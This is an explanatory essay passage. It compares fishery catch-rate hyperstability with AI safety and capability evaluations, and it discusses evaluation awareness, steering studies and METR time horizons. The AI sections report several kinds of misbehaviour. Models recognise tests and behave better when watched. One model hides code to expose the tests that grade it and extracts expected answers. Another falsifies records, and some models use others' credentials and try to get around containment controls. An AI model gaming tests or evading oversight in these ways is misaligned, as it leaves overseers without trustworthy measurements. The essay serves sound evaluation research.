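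For kelp bass, the exponent was between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the measure. For barred sand bass, there was no relationship between catch rate and abundance. Anglers' catch rates for barred sand bass began to fall steeply only after 2003, more than twenty years into the population's decline, and in 1999 party boats landed over two million of the fish. Between 2000 and 2008, the catch rate fell by 70 percent and the total catch by 97 percent.

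Erisman and his co-authors attribute the difference to how the two species spawn. Barred sand bass gather in tens or hundreds of thousands at six main sites in July and August, so boats could return to the same places every summer until hardly any fish came. Kelp bass spawn in groups of tens or hundreds at most of the region's reefs. Anglers depleted these reefs one after another, so the average catch rate fell gradually.

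One weakness in the evidence for barred sand bass is that the power stations mostly took fish about 19 centimetres long, too young to spawn and well below the legal size for anglers. A fall in their numbers would affect anglers' catches only some years later. That delay could hardly last two decades, but the researchers had no diver counts of adults of this species to check against.

The cause of the decline is also uncertain, because the water had warmed since the late 1970s and fewer young fish may have survived. Jarvis et al. (2014) objected that hyperstable catches do not show how much fishing had harmed the bass, or confirm that the fishery had collapsed. They are right about the cause, since an exponent describes how well the catch rate measures abundance and does not explain why the fish declined. But the case for a collapse also rests on the power-station records. Jarvis Mason, Riecke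 and Bellquist attribute the collapse of barred sand bass to a shortage of young fish combined with fishing on the spawning grounds, and recommend limiting fishing in the spawning season.

### Anglers and a lake experiment

Fishery records seldom show whether a catch rate held up because of the behavior of the fish or of the fishers. Dassow, Ross and colleagues separated these causes in an experiment, described in *Experimental demonstration of catch hyperstability from habitat aggregation, not effort sorting* (2020). Over twelve weeks in 2018, they moved largemouth bass out of one basin of a Wisconsin lake, reducing the number there from 352 to 25. Each week, three anglers chosen at random from a group of seven fished the basin with standard tackle. The researchers estimated the number of fish by tagging.

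The exponent relating catch rate to abundance was 0.47, so a loss of 93 percent of the fish lowers the catch rate by about 71 percent. The anglers' skill could not explain this, because the same pool of anglers fished throughout. The bass preferred the shallow water along the shore, where the anglers were casting, though they did not crowd into particular spots. Such loose gathering is common, so many fisheries may be hyperstable without dramatic schooling.

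If novices leave a declining fishery and experts stay, the average catch per angler can stay high even though each expert catches fewer fish. Ward and colleagues (2013), whose work Dassow and his co-authors review, studied rainbow trout in British Columbia. Across lakes open to the public, the exponent relating catch rate to abundance was 0.42, and the lakes with few trout attracted the most experienced anglers. The catch rate was not hyperstable in a set of closed lakes fished by a single angler.

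The table shows the catch rate under several of these exponents for a stock that had lost three-quarters of its fish. A catch rate proportional to abundance would be at 25 percent of its old level.

| Fishery | Exponent *b* | Catch rate left |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fisheries, average | 0.64 to 0.75 | 35% to 41% |
| Cod in the Bonavista corridor | 0.53 | 48% |
| Kelp bass, California | 0.44 to 0.59 | 44% to 54% |
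| Largemouth bass, lake experiment | 0.47 | 52% |
| Rainbow trout, open lakes | 0.42 | 56% |
| Walleye, Wisconsin, spearing | 0.41 to 0.65 | 41% to 57% |
| Walleye, Wisconsin, angling | 0.53 to 0.83 | 32% to 48% |

The walleye figures come from earlier studies that Dassow and his co-authors list. The results depend heavily on the statistical method. A first analysis of the angling data found no hyperstability, but a second, which allowed for measurement errors, estimated the exponent at 0.83.

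Mosley, Dassow and colleagues (2022), in *Species differences, but not habitat, influence catch rate hyperstability*, extended the comparison to six species in 210 Wisconsin lakes. They expected hyperstability to be strongest where good habitat was scarce, but found no consistent effect of habitat. The strength of hyperstability did differ between species, whereas Harley and his co-authors had found little difference among the species they studied.

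### When catch rates follow the stock

Some commercial catch rates follow the stock reasonably well. Salthaug and Godø compared Norwegian trawlers' logbooks with surveys and cohort analysis for cod, haddock and saithe in the northeast Arctic, and found quite similar trends for most species and ages. This shows that a catch rate for Atlantic cod can be informative, as it was for northern cod in 2J. It does not prove that the catch rates were proportional to the stock, because a rate that varies with the stock raised to the power 0.7 also rises and falls with it.

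A catch rate can also fall faster than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperdepletion. This happens when the easily caught fish go first and the rest are harder to hook. In the Pacific, Myers and Boris Worm inferred from Japanese longline catch rates that industrial fishing had removed 80 percent of the tuna and similar fish within 15 years. Hampton and colleagues, in a paper listed in SPC's *Research Publications (2005)*, replied that these catch rates were not a valid index of the whole community of fish. Hampton's co-authors included Shelton Harley, who had worked with Myers on the 2001 comparison.

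Four conditions make hyperstability more likely:

- **Schooling.** The fish gather to spawn, feed or shelter in places that fishers can find again.
- **A shrinking range.** The stock loses area before it loses density, so the remaining grounds still fish well.
- **Improving gear.** Mosley and her co-authors cite this as the cause in a South African shore fishery for leerfish.
- **Fishers free to move.** Boats leave poor grounds for good ones, and weaker fishers drop out. Gillis and Frank (2001), in *Influence of environment and fleet dynamics on catch rates*, found that such movements can also spread the effect of a local change in the fish to catch rates in other areas.

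Northern cod met all four conditions. In the closed trout lakes, the one angler could not choose to fish elsewhere, and the catch rate tracked the number of fish.

When catch rates fall with the stock, some boats give up or go elsewhere, which gives the stock some relief. Under hyperstability, catch rates stay high as the stock shrinks, so boats keep fishing at full strength even when the stock is already small.

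### What assessors do now

Many stocks, particularly of open-ocean and low-value species, have no survey, so assessors still have to use catch rates. Hoyle et al. (2024), in *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment*, give detailed guidance on how to standardise them. They think the most influential result is often the better understanding of the fishery that analysts gain in the process.

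One remedy is to standardise by place, which means fitting a model to the catch rate in each square of the sea, predicting a value for every square, and averaging over the whole area. Suppose a stock occupies 100 equal squares and trawlers catch 100 kg an hour in each. Later, one square yields 400 kg an hour and the other 99 yield 60. If the fleet makes half its tows in the best square, its average rises to 230 kg an hour, but the average over all squares falls to about 63. In 1986 George Winters proposed a coarse version of this method, weighting each division by the cod in it.

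The average is less reliable when some squares go unfished. If boats have abandoned 40 of the 99 poorer squares because they yield only 10 kg an hour, the true average is about 43 kg. An analyst who fills those gaps with the 60 kg from neighbouring squares will overestimate the stock by nearly half. Squares can also be too large: the last dense patch in the Bonavista corridor covered about 100 square kilometres, less than half of one Stellwagen square. Forrestal tested several ways of standardising longline catch rates on simulated data and found that they recovered the population trend with varying success. Adding information on habitat and environment generally improved the results.

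Independent surveys don't depend on where fishers choose to go, and Erisman and his co-authors advise giving catch rates little weight where surveys exist. The 2011 assessors in the Gulf of Maine relied on surveys alone, so they did not mistake the crowding on Stellwagen Bank for a recovery. However, their survey did not sample the bank every time, so its yearly results could jump depending on whether a tow landed there.

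Some surveys are hyperstable themselves. In *Investigating three sources of bias in hook-and-line surveys*, Kuriyama, Branch and colleagues simulated baited-hook surveys and found that the catch rate fell more slowly than the population in every scenario. One reason they examined is that a hook can hold only one fish. If an average of three fish would take each hook, and fish encounter hooks at random, about 95 percent of the hooks fill. With half as many fish, 78 percent still fill, so the catch drops by only 18 percent.

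Assessors can also estimate the exponent instead of assuming that it is 1. Erisman and his co-authors recommend this because the two species they studied differed so much. If a catch rate has fallen by 30 percent, a proportional model implies that 70 percent of the stock remains, while exponents of 0.58 to 0.68, the corrected averages from the 297 series, imply that 54 to 59 percent remains. The correction magnifies random changes in the catch rate as well as real ones. Estimating *b* also requires independent data, and managers who have those data need the catch rate least.

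Where nobody has recorded fishing effort, some researchers use total catches and count a stock as collapsed when its catch drops below 10 percent of the highest on record. *Sustainability Criteria Using Bioeconomic Models to Avoid Surprises* (Smith 2023) describes simulations that Smith and Qingran Li ran to test this rule. The rule missed collapses and counted well-managed stocks as collapsed. It failed worst when the simulated stock had a threshold below which it would die out. If fishing was cheap, boats kept working as the fish became scarce, and the catch was still above 10 percent of its peak when the stock crossed the threshold. By the same rule, northern cod had not collapsed in 1991, when the catch, about 150,000 tonnes, was 19 percent of the 1968 peak.

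## Misbehaviour rates measured in AI models that can recognise a test

Before an AI company releases a language model, evaluators test its safety by putting it in situations where it could cheat, deceive its user or help with something harmful, and counting how often it does. This rate is a proxy for how often the model will misbehave in real use, much as the trawlers' catch rate was a proxy for the amount of cod in the sea. The proxy could fail in a similar way, because some models can recognise when they are being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

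### A true rate times a chance of showing up

For cod, the catch rate was catchability multiplied by abundance. The simplest equivalent for a safety test is

measured rate = p × (1 − a)

Here *p* is the rate at which the model misbehaves in real use, and *a* is the share of tests it recognises. The equation assumes that the model always behaves well in the tests it recognises and behaves in the rest as it does in real use. The unrecognised share, 1 − *a*, plays the same role as catchability did for cod. The table shows an invented example in which this share differs between two models.

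| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in real use (*p*) | 1% | 2% |
| Tests recognised (*a*) | 10% | 60% |
| Measured rate | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Cases in 1,000 tests | 9 | 8 |

Misbehaviour in real use has doubled, but the measured rate has fallen by about a tenth, so an evaluator who saw only the last two rows would report a small improvement. This is worse than hyperstability, in which the measure still moves in the same direction as the true value. In the power model used for the Bonavista corridor, the exponent would be about −0.17.

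Larger changes can also stay hidden. A model that misbehaved in 8 percent of real cases would still show a measured rate of 0.9 percent if it recognised 89 percent of its tests.

An evaluator who knew *a* could correct the measured rate by dividing it by 1 − *a*. For the later model, that gives 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2 percent, which is the true rate. But an evaluator who thought the model recognised only 20 percent of the tests would get 1 percent and conclude that nothing had changed.

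The equation does not make *a* rise with *p*, so the comparison with cod holds only if newer models recognise tests more often and behave better because of it.

### How often models recognise tests

The evidence that recognition is rising is fairly strong. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model that rewarded it for solving tasks and came before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

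Over this stage, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The training included no such tests. In capability tests, which measure what a model can do, the share stayed at zero.

By the equation above, that rise would lower the measured rate by about 19 percent if real misbehaviour did not change. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined closely, the misbehaviour rate went up and down with no significant net change. This could mean either that recognition had little effect on the model there, or that the model's underlying rate rose by about 23 percent and cancelled the effect. The 20.6 percent figure is an average over many tests and may not apply to this one.

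Other models show the same trend. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared versions of OLMo 3, an open model, after three stages of training. The model's reasoning mentioned tests about equally often after the first two stages and much more often after the last, which used reinforcement learning, the same kind of reward-based training as in the o3 study. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 10 to 15 percent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the company's earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

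OpenAI acknowledges the trend in *How we measure alignment* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company wrote that each new generation of models is better at detecting tests. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

The value of *a* for any one model is much less certain, because the estimate depends on how researchers measure it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two methods used on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the first, an automated monitor searched the model's reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test. It found them in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment-test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. In the second, a separate copy of the model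 read the whole record of each run and classified it as a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the runs in every group of tests, and 5.38 percent of the real conversations, as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a typical test name made many of the tests recognisable.

The two methods lead to very different corrections. Dividing a measured rate of 0.8 percent by the unrecognised share gives a true rate of 1.1 percent if the model recognised 26.8 percent of the tests, and 73 percent if it recognised 98.9 percent. The 73 percent figure is surely far too high, because a copy that has the full record and a direct question has more information than a model in the middle of a task. But the 1.1 percent figure may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The LessWrong review describes a case of this in Anthropic's Mythos,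 whose behaviour suggested awareness although its reasoning contained no trace of it.

### Changing what a model recognises

Researchers can alter a model's recognition of a test and see how its behaviour changes. One method, called steering, uses the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers it produces as it works. Researchers find the pattern of activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then subtract it while the model runs.

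Anthropic has done this in its system cards, the reports it publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described the results for Sonnet 4.5 in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

A forum thread, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes a later Anthropic card, probably the one for Claude Opus 4.6. There too, inhibiting one pattern linked to testing reduced mentions of tests and led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". The steered model misbehaved more often than the unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Other patterns, including random controls, had much smaller effects.

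The equation predicts these results if recognition was hiding some misbehaviour. However, subtracting a pattern to remove recognition may also weaken whatever makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the model would then misbehave more even if recognition had never mattered.

Feng and colleagues tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning, and held them at their ordinary level. Holding 5,000 neurons this way reduced mentions of tests from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent to at most 1.4 percent in every model and benchmark they tried.

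QwQ-32B also refused harmful requests less often, even when its reasoning mentioned no test either with or without the change. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons cut the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.5 percent.

Feng and colleagues then divided the total fall in refusals into three parts:

- The loss of the written remarks about tests explained 4 to 10 percent of it, which is within the range of chance.
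- The neurons' direct effect on refusing explained 48 to 57 percent.
- The remaining 39 to 47 percent is an upper limit on the effect of recognition that the model did not write down.

So if the refusal rate fell by 10 points, about 5 of them would be a side effect of the method, unrelated to tests. The result comes from one fairly small model and concerns refusals, not cheating or deception. It is still a good reason to think that steering experiments overstate how much misbehaviour goes unseen because models recognise tests.

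In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models on a coding task with an obvious way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. This sentence reduced the newer model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

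An evaluator who always included the sentence would have seen cheating fall by 87 percent between the two models, but without it cheating fell by 40 percent. The 34 percent may still be too low, because the task was so obviously a trap that the newer model may have recognised it without help. Fable 5.2 cheated on a more ordinary task with flaws in its scoring. The author calls the work very tentative, as it covers one trap and took a couple of days.

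*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when it recognised a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, probably because a model can be in deployment and in a test at once. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that telling a model it is in deployment will make a test seem real.

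Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. On average, the models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

### When a test makes a model look worse

In the equation, recognition can only lower the measured rate, but OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use found the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested how often six models, acting as agents on long tasks with tools, heeded warnings they came across. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

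All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. According to figures in Infobae, the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. A model's belief about what the test measured mattered more than whether it noticed a test. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of the runs in which they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of those in which they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model guarding against planted instructions may well treat a genuine warning as one of them.

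The researchers also changed the prompts. Telling the agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. The researchers matched test runs to real cases only approximately, and all six models were OpenAI's.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found, in a different model, that a model's guess about what a test measures matters. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety.

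A second term in the equation allows for both directions:

measured rate = p × (1 − a + a × k)

Here *k* is the rate of misbehaviour in recognised tests divided by the rate in unrecognised ones. The first example assumed *k* was zero. The table shows the measured rate for a model that misbehaves in 2 percent of real cases and recognises 60 percent of tests. Two of the values of *k* come from peralice's figures, with the extra sentence standing in for recognition.

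| *k* | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (always behaves well in recognised tests) | 0.8% |
| 0.21 (Fable 5.2) | 1.1% |
| 0.93 (Fable 5.1) | 1.9% |
| 1 (recognition makes no difference) | 2.0% |
| 1.5 (behaves worse in recognised tests) | 2.6% |

These tests can err in either direction, so their errors are more like those of the cod research survey in the mid-1980s than those of the trawlers' catch rate. As with the survey, no fixed correction would work for these tests.

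However, the error could make the results more reassuring as models improve. If the model in OpenAI's test guessed the right objective in half its runs and the wrong one in the other half, the success rates above would average 42 percent. If a later model guessed right nine times in ten, the average would be 57 percent, even if it heeded warnings no more often in real use.

### How much a reassuring reading is worth

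A low measured rate is evidence of safety only to the extent that a safe model is more likely to produce it than a dangerous one. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds of danger after the test = odds before × (chance of this reading from a dangerous model ÷ chance of this reading from a safe model)

Of the two invented models from the start of this section, the safe one misbehaves in 1 percent of real cases and the dangerous one in 2 percent. An evaluator thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being the dangerous kind, runs 1,000 tests and finds 8 cases of misbehaviour. A safe model that recognises 10 percent of tests would misbehave in 9 of the 1,000 on average, and in exactly 8 about 13 percent of the time.

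If the dangerous model also recognised only 10 percent of tests, it would produce 18 cases on average, and it would produce exactly 8 only 0.4 percent of the time. Observing 8 cases would then be strong evidence of safety. If it recognised 60 percent, it would produce 8 cases on average, and exactly 8 about 14 percent of the time. The evaluator doesn't know which recognition rate is true, so the value of the result as evidence depends on how likely each rate seems.

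| Chance that a dangerous model would recognise 60% of tests | Chance that the model is dangerous, after the reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 21% |

In the last row, the reading gives the evaluator almost no information, and the chance of danger rises slightly. A 50 percent chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests would leave most of the original worry in place. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. If the dangerous model recognised 55 percent of tests, both models would have a measured rate of 0.9 percent, and no number of tests could tell them apart. For the same reason, the trawlers' good tows in January 1991 were weak evidence of a healthy cod stock.

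In a test of whether OpenAI's o3 would falsify records to avoid a penalty, the model misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs at the end of the stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, and in 0.7 percent by the time OpenAI released it. Over the same period, the share of runs in which its reasoning discussed grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to leave such reasoning out. The researchers wrote that they could not yet tell which. How far the fall in misbehaviour carries over to real use depends on which explanation is right.

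### Copies, internals and real conversations

DFO's scientists could not go back to the autumn of 1986 and repeat their survey, but AI evaluators can run identical copies of a model thousands of times and change one sentence between runs. Hsu and Arnesen did this to separate the effect of a test from the effect of its objective. The method measures how a model responds to a cue, but not how many tests the model had already recognised without one.

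Evaluators can also use a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's activations. Feng and colleagues trained one to tell test texts from deployment texts, and given one of each, it picked out the test text about 81 percent of the time. Such a probe might detect that a model has recognised a test even when the model doesn't write this down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output would miss such cases. But the probe is itself a proxy, and Feng and colleagues note that their interpretation of its results depends on it capturing unwritten awareness correctly.

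Outside evaluators usually cannot look inside commercial models. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without that access, evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including Apollo Research, work with its models and test data.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring). Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

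Data from real use may be the most useful tool. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in those replies. Because the conversations were real, they contained few signs of a test. On all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

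The researchers used this method to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, then checked the forecasts against real use after its release. Including its tests on earlier releases, the study covered about 1.3 million conversations. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with a standard set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the prompts 54 percent.

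Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

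A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that models can recognise replayed conversations as tests if the simulated tool responses contain inconsistencies.

Even so, these checks let developers compare a forecast with what happened after release and estimate how far the measure was off, as tuning was meant to do for the cod assessments. DFO's scientists had to wait years for a year-class to pass through the fishery before they could make the same comparison. But developers need good records of how models behave after release. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) cites a March report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that this kind of monitoring was still underdeveloped.

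### Where the comparison with cod breaks down

Unlike cod, an AI model that recognises a test responds to being measured. Volkswagen's diesel cars, an example in the Issues in Science and Technology essay, are a closer match for such a model. The company's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. According to the essay, AI models can adapt to tests without anyone instructing them to.

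This difference makes the AI problem harder in one respect, because developers and models may learn from a better test what the next one will look like. The essay's explanation is the use of test results in training, but the o3 figures suggest that this is only part of the cause, since recognition of alignment tests rose tenfold in training that did not include them. The difference also helps evaluators. If the problem comes from cues in the test, they can remove the cues or use real conversations and see whether the behaviour changes, whereas DFO could not make the cod spread out again.

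Nobody has shown that AI models are approaching a dangerous hidden threshold, as the cod stock was. Overestimates of the cod stock led to overfishing, which made the next overestimate more harmful. If a safety test misses half of a model's misbehaviour, the company releases a model that misbehaves twice as often as the company reported. That error is serious, but by itself it does not make the next one more harmful.

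Not all current measurements are reassuring. OpenAI also uses automated auditors that search for failures with a large amount of computing power. According to Infobae, these auditors found models that had fabricated records, used other people's credentials and tried to get around controls meant to contain them.

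## Capability tests of AI systems near a developer's risk threshold

Developers use capability tests to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold, a capability level at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. If such a test behaved like the trawlers' catch rate, a model could pass that level while its scores still looked safe. In 2026 two abilities of the strongest models became harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could no longer measure how long a task these models could complete. Tests of hacking skill still gave results, and OpenAI declared that a model had crossed one of the company's risk thresholds.

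### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

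chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^s)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *H* is the model's 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *s* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With an illustrative *s* of 0.85, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

The chance of success is an average over many tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore learns less from six attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of six tasks.

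An outside check suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, that is an error of about five months, so the trend could show that a level is approaching but give only a rough date for reaching it.

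METR may have used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the true one. This error would grow with task length, whereas a constant error would not change the trend, just as a constant catchability would not have changed the trend for cod.

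The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Increasing their horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

### The ceiling of the task suite

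METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. By May, the suite had too few long tasks to measure the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

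The table shows why, using the curve above with *s* at 0.85 and supposing that the five longest tasks each take people 20 hours.

| True 50% horizon | Chance on a one-hour task | Chance on a 20-hour task | Long tasks solved, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 88% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 50 hours | 97% | 69% | 3.4 |
| 200 hours | 99% | 88% | 4.4 |
| 1,000 hours | 99.7% | 97% | 4.8 |

The horizon grows fivefold between the last two rows, but the model solves less than half a task more on average. One badly worded task could change the score by more than that. The short tasks do not help either, because all the strong models solve nearly all of them.

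This failure is easier to detect than a hyperstable catch rate. In January 1991 the trawlers' tows produced a definite but wrong figure of five tonnes an hour. Nothing in the logbooks showed the error, and nobody who read the figure knew that most of the cod had gone. METR's suite gives no usable figure above a certain point, but METR can see where that point lies because the model has almost no failures left to count. A person who reads "at least 16 hours" therefore knows that the true value may be much higher.

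The raw score can still mislead when a test is at its ceiling. In the table, the success rate on 20-hour tasks rises only from 88 to 97 percent while the horizon grows fivefold. In the power model used for cod, that is an exponent of about 0.06, far more hyperstable than the Bonavista corridor. The baited-hook surveys had the same fault, since the catch can barely rise with the number of fish once nearly all the hooks are full. METR avoids the error by converting scores to horizons and not trusting the conversion near the test's ceiling.

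### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June METR (2026) found a second problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, and this method gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

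The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving four honestly, failing two and cheating on four. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 80 percent if they count as successes. Fitting the same curve to these attempts alone gives horizons of about 12, 45 and 100 hours, respectively.

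None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

METR still had to judge whether Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and concluded that it had not. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion was reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump. DFO's scientists reasoned similarly in 1989, when they raised their estimate of the 1984 year-class because one so weak was unlikely given past year-classes. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended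 on its non-public information, though METR reports that the company's review did not change any conclusions.

### Longer tasks and real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives new results on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

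Adding longer tasks lets the test measure longer time horizons, but it does not show whether the horizon measures the ability that matters. The tasks in METR's suite have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and most work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of forecasts of rapid AI progress, compares the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. He calculates that on real work, agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

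OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

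Naam is right that the benchmark overstates how long a task agents can handle in practice. His comparison of growth rates is less reliable, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they assign harder tasks as models improve, the success rate at a given task length understates progress. The fishers' choice of grounds distorted the catch rate in much the same way.

The direction of a measurement error also matters when watching for a threshold. A benchmark that overstates an AI system's ability triggers a warning too early, whereas the cod catch rates delayed the warning because they overstated the stock.

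### Shorter doubling times in cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) computes similar horizons for hacking. In its narrow suite, models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, and AISI reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* it put the figure at 4.7 months, based on its data up to February 2026. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A government that had planned on the November figure would have prepared too late, though AISI corrected it within three months.

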